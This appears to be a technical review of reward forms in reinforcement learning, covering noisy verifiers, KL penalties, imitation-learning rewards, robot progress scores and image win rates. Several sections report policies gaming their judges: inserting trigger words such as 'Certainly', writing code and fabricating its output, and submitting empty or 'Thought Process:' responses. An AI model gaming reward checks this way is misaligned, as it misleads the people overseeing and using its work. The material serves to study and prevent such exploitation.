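| Wang and colleagues, policies | Starting policy | Bradley-Terry score or log-odds | Labels, principles, reasoning and apparently the judge's base model |
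| Chen and colleagues, main comparison | Starting policy, checker model, GRPO | Binary verdict or share of supported claims | Evidence, treatment of unsupported claims, training length |
| Chen and colleagues, rating | Starting policy, checker model, type of evidence | Binary verdict or rating from 0 to 10 | Scoring instructions |
| Fan and colleagues, policies | Starting policy, judge, criteria, GRPO | Log-odds, probability or clipped log-odds | None apparent |
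| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, original criteria | Starting policy, criteria, GRPO | Weighted sum, all-or-nothing groups or one overall score | How many criteria the judge reads at once |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ProRubric | Starting policy, grouped criteria, GRPO | All-or-nothing or four levels of credit | Scoring instructions |

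## Experiments with errors in the reward and with heavy optimisation

Most of the experiments so far compared forms of reward without controlling the judge's errors. Verifiers can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites one test on maths problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judging the same problems rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The harm from such errors depends mainly on whether the policy can learn to cause them.

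### Why random errors can be tolerable

Let r* be the true reward, 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let r be the reward that the verifier gives. The false-positive rate a is the chance that a wrong response gets a 1, and the false-negative rate b is the chance that a correct response gets a 0. If errors depend on nothing except whether the response is correct, a correct response earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. In one formula:

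average of r = a + (1 − a − b) · r*

With the language model above, correct responses receive an average reward of 0.838 and wrong ones 0.336. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant a and leaves the true signal multiplied by J = 1 − a − b, which is 0.502 here. The average update points in the right direction when J is positive. If J is 0, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

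With a KL penalty, errors also change where training ends, because they have the same effect on the best policy as replacing β with β/J. On Tim's problem at β = 0.1, the starting model went from 0.1% to 96% with accurate verdicts, but would reach only 13% with J = 0.502.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested the role of J by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python, without a KL penalty, and adding errors to its unit-test results. According to Gupta and Joshi, training slowed when J was positive, stalled when it was zero and collapsed when it was negative.

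Two verifiers with the same J can still differ in how noisy their updates are. Suppose the policy solves a problem in 1% of attempts. A verifier with a false negative rate of b = 0.1 and no false positives has J = 0.9, and every response it accepts is correct. A verifier with a false positive rate of a = 0.1 and no false negatives has the same J, but only 9% of the responses it accepts are correct. The effects of the wrong responses vary from batch to batch and cancel out over many updates, but they dominate any single update.

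Two further experiments tested the two kinds of error separately. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths with each kind in turn. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained two models to add and subtract long decimals. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Experiment | No errors | Random false negatives | Random false positives |
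|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity*, 10% errors | 48.4 | 47.8 | 46.8 |
| *Rate or Fate?*, mostly one kind, J = 0.3 | 20.8 | 16.0 | 14.6 |
| Egashira and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B, 50% errors | 85.6 | 84.1 | 82.2 |
| Egashira and colleagues, OLMo3-7B, 50% errors | 93.5 | 80.0 | 87.4 |

False positives did more damage than false negatives in three of the four rows, but false negatives clearly did more in the last.

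Developers who know both error rates can correct the reward for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) replaces r with (r − a)/(1 − a − b). For a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted response then earns 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14, so correct responses earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0. In its maths experiments at these rates, the corrected runs did better than the uncorrected ones and came close to runs without reward errors. GRPO's normalisation cancels any scale and offset, including this correction, so developers have to apply the correction after normalising. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) uses a similar correction with reward models that output continuous scores, but first turns the scores into 1 or 0 with a threshold.

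### Flipping rewards on purpose

The best-known claim that training tolerates errors in the reward comes from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests. The reward was the share of tests passed, so it had four levels rather than two. A response without a properly marked block of code got −0.25 instead.

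The main experiment flipped the test results of all 16 responses to a prompt together, with probability p. A flip turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every normalised weight. On average, each weight is therefore 1 − 2p times its correct value. The table shows the average reward on 90 other problems late in training, measured with the true tests. The untrained model scored 0.487.

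| Share of groups flipped | 0 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on true tests | 0.890 | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.870 | 0.806 | 0.355 |

Performance fell only slightly at flip rates up to 30%, then by 8 points at 40%. Training failed at 50%, where results differed widely between the four runs. The small losses are uncertain, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues never flipped the penalty for missing code, so some useful signal remained at every rate.

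Flipping whole groups is a mild kind of error because it never mixes true and false verdicts within a group, whereas flipping individual responses or test results can put a wrong response above a right one in the same group. The best reward was 0.900 with no flipping, 0.891 when the researchers flipped 10% of whole groups, 0.864 when they flipped 10% of individual responses, and 0.854 when they flipped 10% of individual test results.

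A smaller experiment used multiple-choice science questions, where the reward for an answer is binary. The best accuracy was 60.0% without errors, 60.4% with 5% of groups flipped and 60.3% with 30%. The researchers ran each setting only once and used a different algorithm from the coding experiment, so they caution against concluding that binary rewards tolerate errors better than graded ones.

They also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true reward peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's own scores kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90% of true passes, but the smaller one wrongly passed more failures. They did one run per judge. When they instead flipped 10% or 20% of groups at random, the same policy model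 ended within 0.01 of its peak on average, so the smaller judge's errors probably did more harm than the random flips.

Tolerance of reward errors also depends on the model being trained. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on maths when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, against 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4. Qwen models can be unusually tolerant of errors. In another experiment, entirely random rewards raised a Qwen maths model's accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

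*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that some earlier evidence of robustness came from "noisy" data that still contained many correct labels. Its experiments used the model's own incorrect answers as the wrong labels. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, training on these labels lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. The correction for known error rates did not help, because these errors depend on the question.

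### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Suppose a judge accepts any solution to Tim's problem that opens with "Certainly", right or wrong. The policy answers correctly 20% of the time and opens with "Certainly" in 2% of its responses. The false-positive rate, a, is 2% and J is 0.98, so according to the formula the flaw should hardly matter. But responses that open with "Certainly" always earn 1, while the others earn 0.2 on average, so training makes the word more common and a rises. Once every response opens with "Certainly", a is 1, J is 0 and the policy learns nothing more about arithmetic.

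The derivation fails here because it treats *a* as a constant, but the policy controls it. Egashira and colleagues tested flaws of this kind by adding them to an exact checker of sums, and they used a binary reward throughout. Before training, the Qwen model solved 20.6% of the problems and the OLMo model solved 16.2%.

| Flaw added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
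| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rejecting a format did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid it. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

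The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different kinds of response. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" mostly put the word before sound working. Policies rewarded for "python" wrote code for the sum, then made up its output. To measure this, the researchers calculated the average true advantage of the responses that contained a trigger before training. A negative value means those responses were worse than average.

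The result also depended on how common the trigger was at the start. OLMo used the phrase "reason step by" in 12.8% of responses, with an average advantage of −0.13, and rewarding it reduced the true reward to 0.02. "Let me verify" had a similar average advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of responses, and the true reward reached 0.89 when that phrase was the trigger.

A verifier's initial error rate can therefore be misleading. In another experiment, the researchers made the verifier accept wrong answers on only one side of the true value. This cut the initial false-positive rate, but the policies ended up worse, perhaps because they learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

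When the checker accepted "python" responses only half of the time, the policy did not exploit the flaw, and training was close to normal. This suggests a risk in thresholding a judge's output. If a judge assigns p = 0.6 to every response with some flaw, a threshold of 0.5 accepts all of them, as in the runs that collapsed. Sampling the verdict or using p as the reward would give them an average reward of only 0.6, less than a clearly correct answer would get. Egashira and colleagues did not test rewards based on p, so the comparison is a prediction.

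Trained judges also have exploitable flaws. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, 94% of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. In another, training against a binary judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on maths, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty responses. Fine-tuning the judge on the strings it had wrongly accepted prevented the collapses, but a new search found other strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

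Occasional access to an accurate verifier also helps. Egashira and colleagues found that using one at every tenth step was mostly enough to rescue runs that had levelled off. Runs with the "python" flaw needed it at every second step. The policies usually kept using the trigger but gave correct answers alongside it.

### Over-optimisation with learned scores

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that as optimising against a learned reward moved a policy further from its starting model, the policy's true quality eventually began to fall.

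Later experiments reviewed by Gupta and Joshi show the same gap with newer kinds of judge. In one, researchers trained a policy with GRPO against a process reward model, and 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when they rephrased the responses, so much of the gain came from wording. In another, a weak judge credited medical answers for meeting criteria. Among the criteria it newly credited, the share that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. In a third, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps.

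Reasoning judges don't necessarily solve the problem. Policies trained with them also learned to fool the stronger judge that researchers used to measure true quality, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

### When a KL penalty cannot contain the errors

Developers use a KL penalty partly to keep the policy near text where the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail if the reward occasionally contains enormous errors. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error.

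The argument depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential such as exp(−t) or exp(−t/100). Imagine a policy that changes in only one way: it makes responses with a reward above some very high threshold t more frequent, until they are 10/t of its output. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward, because each of these responses earns more than t. If their original share was q and their new share is s, the cost is

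KL = s · log(s/q) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s)/(1 − q))

The table gives this quantity for a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, and for a light tail, where it is exp(−t).

| Threshold t | New share above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

As the threshold rises, the KL stays close to 10 with the light tail but shrinks towards zero with the heavy tail. The policy in the bottom row behaves like the starting model 99.99% of the time, so its true quality hardly changes, yet its average reward has risen by at least 10 with almost no KL. No positive β prevents this. In the formula for the best policy, Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) under the starting model, and with a heavy upper tail that average is infinite, so no best policy exists.

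By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. A light tail alone is not enough, because an error that depends on quality can still ruin training.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in practice. For 16,000 responses from a Llama model, the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model called Starling followed a roughly normal distribution, which is light-tailed. They also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. Producing the best sequence in 1% of responses would have added less than 0.03 to the average reward at a KL of 13.35, though a stronger search might find worse cases. Since over-optimisation happens anyway, they suspect that the usual cause is dependence between error and quality.

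### Which forms have a limit

| Form of reward | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, or verdict probability p | 0 | 1 |
| log p, or log-probability of a known answer | No limit | 0 |
| Bradley-Terry score, or log-odds | No limit | No limit |

The heavy-tail argument requires rewards with no upper limit, so among these forms it applies only to Bradley-Terry scores and log-odds. For a reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average reward to the square root of KL/2, so the KL of 0.002 in the bottom row of the earlier table could change it by only about 0.03. Having no lower limit causes a different problem, the very large penalties described earlier.

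Normalisation also weakens the argument. In a group of eight under GRPO, no response can have a weight above 2.65, however far its score is above the rest. An extreme score still gets the largest weight, but that weight can no longer grow enough to offset how rarely such scores occur.

The limit on the reward has to apply to each response. Kwa and colleagues show that passing the average reward through a bounded curve doesn't help, because the policy can get close to the maximum through a few responses with extreme reward errors. Limits can also misrepresent the goal. For example, an agent that trades shares should take rare, huge gains and losses into account, but clipping would give it the same reward for a huge loss as for any other loss beyond the limit, and likewise for gains.

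The log-sigmoid transformation of Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, log σ(s − s_ref), puts an upper limit on a Bradley-Terry score s by comparing it with the score of a reference response. Here is what two extra points of score are worth at different levels:

| Score relative to the reference | Gain in raw score | Gain after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| From −4 to −2 | 2 | 1.89 |
| From −2 to 0 | 2 | 1.43 |
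| From 0 to 2 | 2 | 0.57 |
| From 4 to 6 | 2 | 0.02 |

Well below the reference, the transformation changes little. Above it, returns diminish quickly, and a response that matches the reference can increase its transformed reward by at most log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 1, a response can therefore gain no more than a factor of 2 over one that matches the reference, however high its score. With β = 0.1, the limit is a factor of 1,024.

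GRPO's normalisation largely undoes this protection. If three responses score 4, 6 and 8 points above the reference, the transformed rewards are −0.0182, −0.0025 and −0.0003. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives weights of −1.41, +0.57 and +0.84, so the update is about as strong as one from raw scores.

### A flawed threshold or a flawed score

A binary reward doesn't push a policy to keep improving a response that already passes, but the policy can still collapse, as the "python" and empty-response cases show. A wrong response that passes gets the same reward as a perfect one, so the policy only has to find one easy way of passing.

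Whether a continuous reward would do better depends on how confident the judge is in its mistake. Suppose a good response has p = 0.95 and a flawed response also passes a threshold of 0.5. The table shows how much higher the reward is for the good response than for the flawed one.

| Judge's p for the flawed response | Binary | p | log p | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | +0.35 | +0.46 | +2.54 |
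| 0.999 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −3.96 |

If the judge is uncertain about the flawed response, every continuous form steers the policy away from it, the log-odds most strongly. If the judge is confidently wrong, as the classifier was about the $42 solution, the log-odds do the most harm. A bounded continuous reward such as p therefore avoids the worst outcome in both rows, although GRPO's normalisation can enlarge the small negative difference in the second row.

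Experiments comparing exploitation under different forms of reward have given conflicting results. When Chen and colleagues asked one checker for either a binary verdict or a rating from 0 to 10, the policy exploited the rating. Gupta and Joshi describe a maths experiment by Huang and colleagues with the opposite pattern, in which a policy learned to fool a verifier that wrote out its verdict but not a discriminative one, which classifies a response directly. Simple tricks fooled verifiers that wrote out their verdicts in up to 77.9% of cases. But the two types of verifier were different models with different training, so the result may reflect how each one judged the answers rather than the form of its output.

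## Evidence from imitation learning, robotics and image generation

A chatbot's response usually earns a single reward. A robot or game-playing agent takes many steps in each attempt, called an episode, and often earns a reward at every step, so training maximises the total. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing when each response earns only one, but when every step earns a reward, the total grows or shrinks by that constant at each step, so it depends on how long the episode lasts.

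### A classifier as the reward

Adversarial imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. A classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. Its output D is the probability that a step came from the expert, although some papers define D the other way round. The agent's reward rises with D, so the agent learns to act in ways the discriminator can't tell from the expert's. The discriminator keeps learning from the agent's latest behaviour, whereas most reward models for language stay frozen during training.

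Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) show in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* that the best possible classifier's log-odds equal the logarithm of the ratio of how often the expert takes a step to how often the agent does. If the expert takes a step twice as often as the agent, D, the classifier's probability that the step came from the expert, is 2/3. Once the agent matches the expert exactly, D is 0.5 for every step.

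Researchers have turned the same D into a reward in several ways:

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | +0.11 | +0.69 | +2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | +2.20 |

The first comes from GAIL, the original adversarial imitation method, and is always positive. The second is always negative. The third, used in AIRL, is the log-odds, which equals the sum of the other two.

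Suppose an expert picks up a cup in ten steps. The episode ends when the robot succeeds, when it knocks the cup over, or after 50 steps. The table gives the total reward for three behaviours.

| Behaviour | Steps | D at each step | −log(1 − D) | log D | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knocks the cup over | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.6 | −1.4 |
| Picks the cup up | 10 | 0.8 | 16.1 | −2.2 | 13.9 |
| Hovers near the cup | 50 | 0.3 | 17.8 | −60.2 | −42.4 |

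The classifier correctly gives the highest D to picking up the cup, but only the log-odds reward makes that behaviour the best choice. With −log(1 − D), the robot gets the most total reward by hovering, because 50 small rewards add up to more than ten larger ones. With log D, every step's reward is negative, so the robot does best by knocking the cup over to end the episode. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the first effect survival bias and the second termination bias.

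The log-odds don't always avoid the problem. Early in training, the classifier easily recognises the agent's clumsy steps, so most log-odds are negative. If picking up the cup had D = 0.4 at each step, its total reward would be −4.1, and knocking the cup over would again have a higher total.

### What the early experiments found

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that even an optimal classifier can reward the wrong behaviour. In its example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another agent steps back from state 2 to state 1 once before completing the same route. The classifier gives D = 0 to the step back, 0.5 to the step from state 1 to state 2, and 2/3 to the final step. With −log(1 − D) as the reward and a discount of 1% per step, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the loop earns 2.44, because the step back, which earns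 nothing, lets the agent collect the first reward twice.

They also tested the bias with a reward that was not learned. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, they fixed D at 0.5, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 for each step it stayed up. It reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations. A good score on Hopper can therefore come from the reward being positive rather than from imitation.

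The same positive sign hurt learning when speed mattered. Kostrikov and colleagues collected 600 human demonstrations of a simulated robot arm reaching for a block or pushing it beside another. An agent trained with the reward −log(1 − D) completely failed to copy them.

Most algorithms give the agent zero reward for ever after an episode ends, which is worse than any positive reward and better than any negative one. Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by adding an artificial "absorbing" state that the agent enters at that point and never leaves. The classifier also scores this state, so the agent receives a learned reward for having finished. If the expert usually finishes early, being in the absorbing state resembles expert behaviour, so its reward is high. With this change, their agent learned the robot-arm tasks.

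Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, tested these choices on a much larger scale. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, with 11 demonstrations per task, and randomly varied more than 50 settings. For each reward, they reported the 95th percentile of performance, which approximates the result of trying about 13 random configurations and keeping the best. This makes it less likely that a reward ranks first only because the other settings happened to suit it.

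In five of the tasks, better behaviour led to longer episodes. On these tasks, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards when there was no absorbing state. Adding the absorbing state removed this advantage, which is good evidence that the advantage came from episode length.

With the absorbing state, the best reward depended on whether a trained agent or humans supplied the demonstrations. The log-odds did best on every task with demonstrations from a trained agent, though log D was only marginally worse. With human demonstrations, −log(1 − D) did best.

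Orsini and colleagues suspect that the penalty for imperfect imitation explains this reversal. With episodes of equal length and an optimal classifier, the log-odds reward minimises KL(agent ‖ expert), which is infinite if the agent does something the expert never does. The −log(1 − D) reward minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit. An agent may be unable to match a human exactly. In these tasks, for example, people could stop when they finished, but the agent always had to act for 200 steps. This explanation rests on only two tasks with human data.

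A fourth reward, from the FAIRL method, did much worse than the others. It multiplies the log-odds by the odds and reverses the sign, so D = 0.9 gives −20 and D = 0.99 gives −455. Clipping extreme values improved its performance significantly. Rescaling the agent's observations often changed performance far more than changing the form of the reward did.

### What later work changed

Later studies do not support the view that a reward without a fixed sign is the best default. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared several rewards across four imitation algorithms. The positive logarithmic reward worked well on typical control tasks, while the supposedly unbiased one suited only certain kinds of task. Many standard control tasks reward an agent for staying upright, so the positive reward's bias toward survival may simply suit them.

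Chirra and colleagues searched for a better reward automatically. A language model proposed 200 formulas, and the researchers trained an agent with each on a small version of the game Space Invaders. With x for the log-odds, the winner was

r(x) = 0.5 · σ(x) · (tanh(x) + 1)

This equals σ(x) · σ(2x), so it always lies between 0 and 1. The next table compares it with GAIL's reward.

| Log-odds x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
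|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| Discovered reward | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Chirra and colleagues found that steps with log-odds near −2 came from almost random behaviour. GAIL gives such a step 18% of the reward it gives a step that the classifier cannot distinguish from the expert's, while the discovered reward function gives it less than 1%.

On Space Invaders, the new reward raised the normalised score by 12.5% over GAIL. It also outperformed all the older rewards on two other small games and had the highest average score on a set of simulated robots, though AIRL's median was slightly higher on the robots. These results are averaged over 16 runs. The new reward's advantage over GAIL depended on how the researchers regularised the classifier, and appeared with three of the five methods they tried.

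Chirra and colleagues suggest that keeping the reward between 0 and 1 stabilises training. These bounds alone aren't enough, because using D itself as the reward, which has the same bounds, did worse on Space Invaders than the steeper discovered formula. The discovered reward is also always positive, so it still favours long episodes, which probably suits games that end when the player loses.

AIRL did slightly better than GAIL on the simulated robots, where every episode lasted 1,000 steps, but it did poorly on the games, where episodes could end early. Chirra and colleagues attribute the poor results to AIRL's mostly negative rewards.

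### The same transformations for a single response

When each response receives only one reward, survival and termination bias disappear, because no response can collect the reward more often than another. The three transformations still differ in where they are steep. With p in place of D, log D becomes the log p of earlier sections, which is steepest near p = 0, while −log(1 − p) is steepest near p = 1. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, using −log(1 − p) as the reward multiplies a response's starting probability by 1/(1 − p). Raising p from 0.9 to 0.999 then makes a response 100 times as likely relative to the others, compared with 1.11 times for log p. Because −log(1 − p) has no upper limit, a judge that gives a bad response a p near 1 does as much damage as with the log-odds.

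Length matters again when a language model works as an agent over many turns, or when a process reward model scores every step of its reasoning. If all the scores are positive and the algorithm adds them up, a response with more steps can get a higher total. Subtracting the group's mean from the totals doesn't correct this, since the responses have different numbers of steps.

### Predictable but useless behaviour

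VIPER, the method in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, rewards the agent with the log-likelihood of each new frame under a video model of expert behaviour, so it needs no classifier. Maximising this likelihood is different from behaving like the expert. The paper gives the example of a coin that lands on heads 60% of the time. Over 1,000 flips, a typical sequence has about 600 heads, but the most probable single sequence is all heads. Its log-likelihood is −511, compared with −673 for a typical sequence. An agent that chose the flips to maximise log-likelihood would choose heads every time.

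The proposed solution is to minimise KL(agent ‖ video model), which adds a second term to the objective:

average log-likelihood + entropy of the agent's behaviour

Entropy measures how varied the behaviour is. An agent that always chooses heads has zero entropy, so its total stays at −511. An agent that chooses heads 60% of the time has an entropy of 673, which brings its total to 0, the highest possible value.

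Computing this entropy for video is impractical, so VIPER adds an exploration bonus. One version rewards the agent for reaching situations where the predictions of several models differ. On simulated control tasks, the agent's behaviour collapsed without the bonus, and giving the bonus the same weight as the likelihood improved performance.

The bonus did not remove every shortcut. In a set of robot-arm tasks, the arm barely moves between adjacent video frames, especially at the start of a demonstration, so the video model gave high likelihood to an arm that stayed still, and the trained policies rarely moved. Keeping only every fourth frame made the expert's movement visible and helped the agents learn. Giving the model more previous frames also improved performance on the control tasks, up to a point.

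Unfamiliar but irrelevant details caused another problem. In the expert videos of Pong, the opponent never scores. Once the opponent scored during the agent's training, the scoreboard showed a number that was not in the video model's training data, and the agent began to play erratically. Hiding the scoreboard made the learned policies more stable.

In tests on 28 tasks, VIPER performed nearly as well as agents trained with the true reward on control tasks and Atari games. It outperformed them on the robot-arm tasks, where the true reward arrives only after a long sequence of correct actions. The robot-arm result therefore reflects how often each reward arrives as well as its form.

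The coin problem also applies to a single written response, since text is a sequence of tokens. A language model rewarded for the likelihood of its text could learn to write the most predictable response rather than a typical good one. The log-probability of a token is also never positive, so adding tokens cannot raise the total. This favours short responses for the same reason that log D favours short episodes. Dividing by length removes the incentive to be short, but predictable text still scores well.

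### Success detectors and progress scores for robots

A robot can receive a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a reward gives no guidance until the robot first reaches the goal. Graded progress scores can reward partial success, and researchers increasingly get them from vision-language models, which take images or video and text as input.

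In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) compared binary and progress rewards on three simulated tasks. They trained one vision-language model to predict success or failure from a video of the whole episode, another to predict progress from 0 to 1, and a third to predict progress on a scale from 1 to 5. All the labels came from the simulator. They then used each model to improve a policy that had already learned from demonstrations, with three runs per setting.

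Both progress rewards did nearly as well as the simulator's true success signal, but the learned success reward did much worse. Progress scores from 1 to 5 worked about as well as continuous ones. The true signal was also binary, so the binary form cannot explain the poor result. The learned detector must have lost information that the true signal contained. It may have done worse because a mistaken success verdict changes the reward from 0 to 1, whereas a mistaken progress score may be off by only one level.

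The comparison suggests that a vision-language model can learn to judge progress more reliably than success. It doesn't show whether a success detector's probability would make a better reward than its binary output, because the models learned from different labels.

Lee and colleagues also measured how reward accuracy affects training. They took versions of the five-level model from different stages of its training and used each as the reward. Versions with smaller average errors produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

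They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with 20 test attempts for each result:

| Reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human verdict, 1 or 0 | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 1 to 5 | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, 1 to 5 | 10% | 45% |

The human's binary verdicts gave the best results, and the two graded rewards gave widely different ones. With only 20 attempts, the gaps between the human and RoboReward could be due to chance, but the 40-point gap between RoboReward and Gemini on the first task is unlikely to be. In this experiment, the reward's accuracy seems to matter more than whether it is graded.

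Graded scores can still work better than a perfectly accurate binary success signal. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026), a simulated robot learned to open a microwave. It performed better when trained with RoboReward's graded score for the whole episode than with the simulator's success signal of 1 or 0, and better still with methods that gave a reward at every step.

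Progress scores at every step bring back the problem of episode length. A robot whose progress rises evenly from 0.1 to 1 over ten steps earns a total of 5.5, while a robot that reaches 0.8 and stays there for 50 steps earns 40. Rewarding the change in progress avoids this, because the changes add up to 1 for the first robot and 0.8 for the second, however long they take.

The quality of the progress estimate matters too. *Large Reward Models* (2026) used four progress models to train policies with the same algorithm and settings. Success rates ranged from 51.1% to 58.9%, and the paper's own model produced the highest. With only one policy trained per model, training noise could account for some of the 8-point spread. In *SRPO* (2025), performance with one progress estimator stalled at around 85%, apparently because the estimator gave too little useful information about failed attempts.

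Progress labels are often based on time, so a frame 40% of the way through a successful video gets a score of 0.4. These scores only rise as the video goes on, but a robot that drops an object is further from its goal than it was a moment earlier. *Event2Reward* (2026) therefore also trains its model on events in the robot's own attempts. If the robot drops an object and then recovers it, the score at the drop must be lower than the scores before and after.

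A model can put the frames of a video in the right order and still misjudge whether the task succeeded. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that tests of ordering, score accuracy, preferences, success detection and policy performance check different properties.

### Win rates for generated images

In image generation, each output again receives one reward. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with GRPO, generating eight images per prompt. With ordinary reward models, the scores kept rising while the images got worse. The reward model HPSv2 led to oversaturated colours, and UnifiedReward led to unnaturally dark images. The researchers attribute this to GRPO amplifying tiny score differences, which they call "illusory advantage".

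Their method asks a judge to compare every pair of images for the same prompt. An image's reward is its win rate:

w = number of other images it beats / 7

The table compares policies trained on the same 5,000 prompts. The first two tests measure how well images match their prompts. ImageReward measures image quality, and none of the policies used it in training.

| Reward in training | UniGenBench | T2I-CompBench | ImageReward |
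|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 48.2 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 46.8 | 1.34 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.8 | 49.2 | 1.30 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 50.2 | 1.38 |
| Win rates | 69.5 | 51.9 | 1.44 |

Win rates did best on all three. Their lead over UnifiedReward was 5.8 points on UniGenBench but only 1.7 on T2I-CompBench. Wang, Li and colleagues created UniGenBench themselves and generated its prompts the same way as the training prompts, so the smaller lead may better predict the lead in other uses.

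The quality scores did not reflect the problem that motivated the method. Training on either HPSv2 or UnifiedReward raised the ImageReward score above the untrained model's, even though the resulting images showed the oversaturated and dark styles. The evidence that win rates avoid these styles therefore comes mainly from looking at the images.

Wang, Li and colleagues argue that win rates help because they vary more within a group than ordinary scores do. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes any difference in overall spread. If the judge's preferences form a consistent ranking, eight images always have win rates of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, which normalise to weights of ±0.22, ±0.65, ±1.09 and ±1.53. These weights are the same whether the images differ greatly or hardly at all, so win rates also turn trivial differences into full-sized updates.

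Win rates change how the weight is shared among images. Under ordinary scores, one image with an extreme score can get a weight of up to 2.65, but under win rates the top image in a consistent ranking gets only 1.53. Direct comparison may also be more accurate than separate scores when two images are very similar. If so, more of the small differences would reflect real quality.

The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because the pairwise judge was a different model, UnifiedReward-Think. Ranking the images by UnifiedReward's own scores and training on the ranks would show the effect of the reward's form alone. Pairwise comparison could also work for written responses, since it needs only several outputs for one prompt. It would take more computation, because eight responses need 28 comparisons but only eight separate scores. A win rate also has no zero point, just as a Bradley-Terry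 score has none.
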